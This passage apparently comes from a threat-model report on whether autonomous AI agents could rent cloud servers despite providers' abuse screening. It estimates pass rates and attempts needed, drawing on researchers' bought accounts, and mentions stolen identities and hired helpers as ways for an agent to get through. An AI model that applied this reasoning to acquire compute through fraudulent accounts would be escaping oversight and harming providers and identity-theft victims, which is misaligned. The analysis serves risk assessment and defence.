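The missing figures matter more for some conclusions than for others. In the earlier invented example, a provider blocked 98,000 attempts and later detected 1,000 passes. Test purchases of accounts offer some guide to the probability of detecting a pass. Within a month, Google disabled 68% of the phone-verified accounts that researchers had bought, while Twitter suspended only 5% of accounts bought from web shops. The rate for cloud accounts could fall outside this range, but both figures at least come from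 companies looking for abuse among their own accounts.

The low estimate of porosity uses the 68% and assumes that every refused applicant was an abuser. The high estimate uses the 5% and assumes that half the refused applicants were honest. The table treats attempts as independent. The last three rows also assume that an account lasts two weeks on average, and the final row uses the blogging agent's surplus of $32 a week, or $64 over the life of an account.

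| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 68% | 5% |
| Total passes | 1,471 | 20,000 |
| Abusive attempts blocked | 98,000 | 49,000 |
| Porosity | 1.5% | 29% |
| Chance of getting an account in 5 attempts | 7% | 82% |
| Chance of getting an account in 100 attempts | 77% | Almost 100% |
| Attempts a week to keep one account open | 34 | 1.7 |
| Attempts a week to keep eight accounts open | 270 | 14 |
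| Most the agent could afford to pay per attempt | $0.95 | $18.55 |

Throughout this range, the provider stops most abusive attempts, and someone who can make 100 independent attempts will probably get an account. But an offender with only five usable identities would probably fail at one end of the range and probably succeed at the other. The prospects also change completely for an agent that needs eight large servers and rents each through a separate account. Making 270 applications a week would give the provider many chances to spot a pattern, while 14 might pass for ordinary business. The agent's finances change too, because a stolen identity or a hired helper would probably cost more than $0.95 but might cost less than $18.55.

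An agent that rents a server only to run on it, and pays its bills, may be harder to detect than any of the accounts researchers bought. If the detection rate were 1% and half the refusals were of honest customers, porosity would be 67%, and the provider would no longer stop most attempts.

All these figures describe the criminals who currently apply. If agents succeeded only a tenth as often, perhaps because they lacked documents, their porosity would be between 0.15% and 2.9%, and their chance of getting at least one account in 100 attempts would be between 14% and 95%. If agents found a method that the provider had never seen, they could succeed more often than criminals do, and then even the high estimate would be too low.
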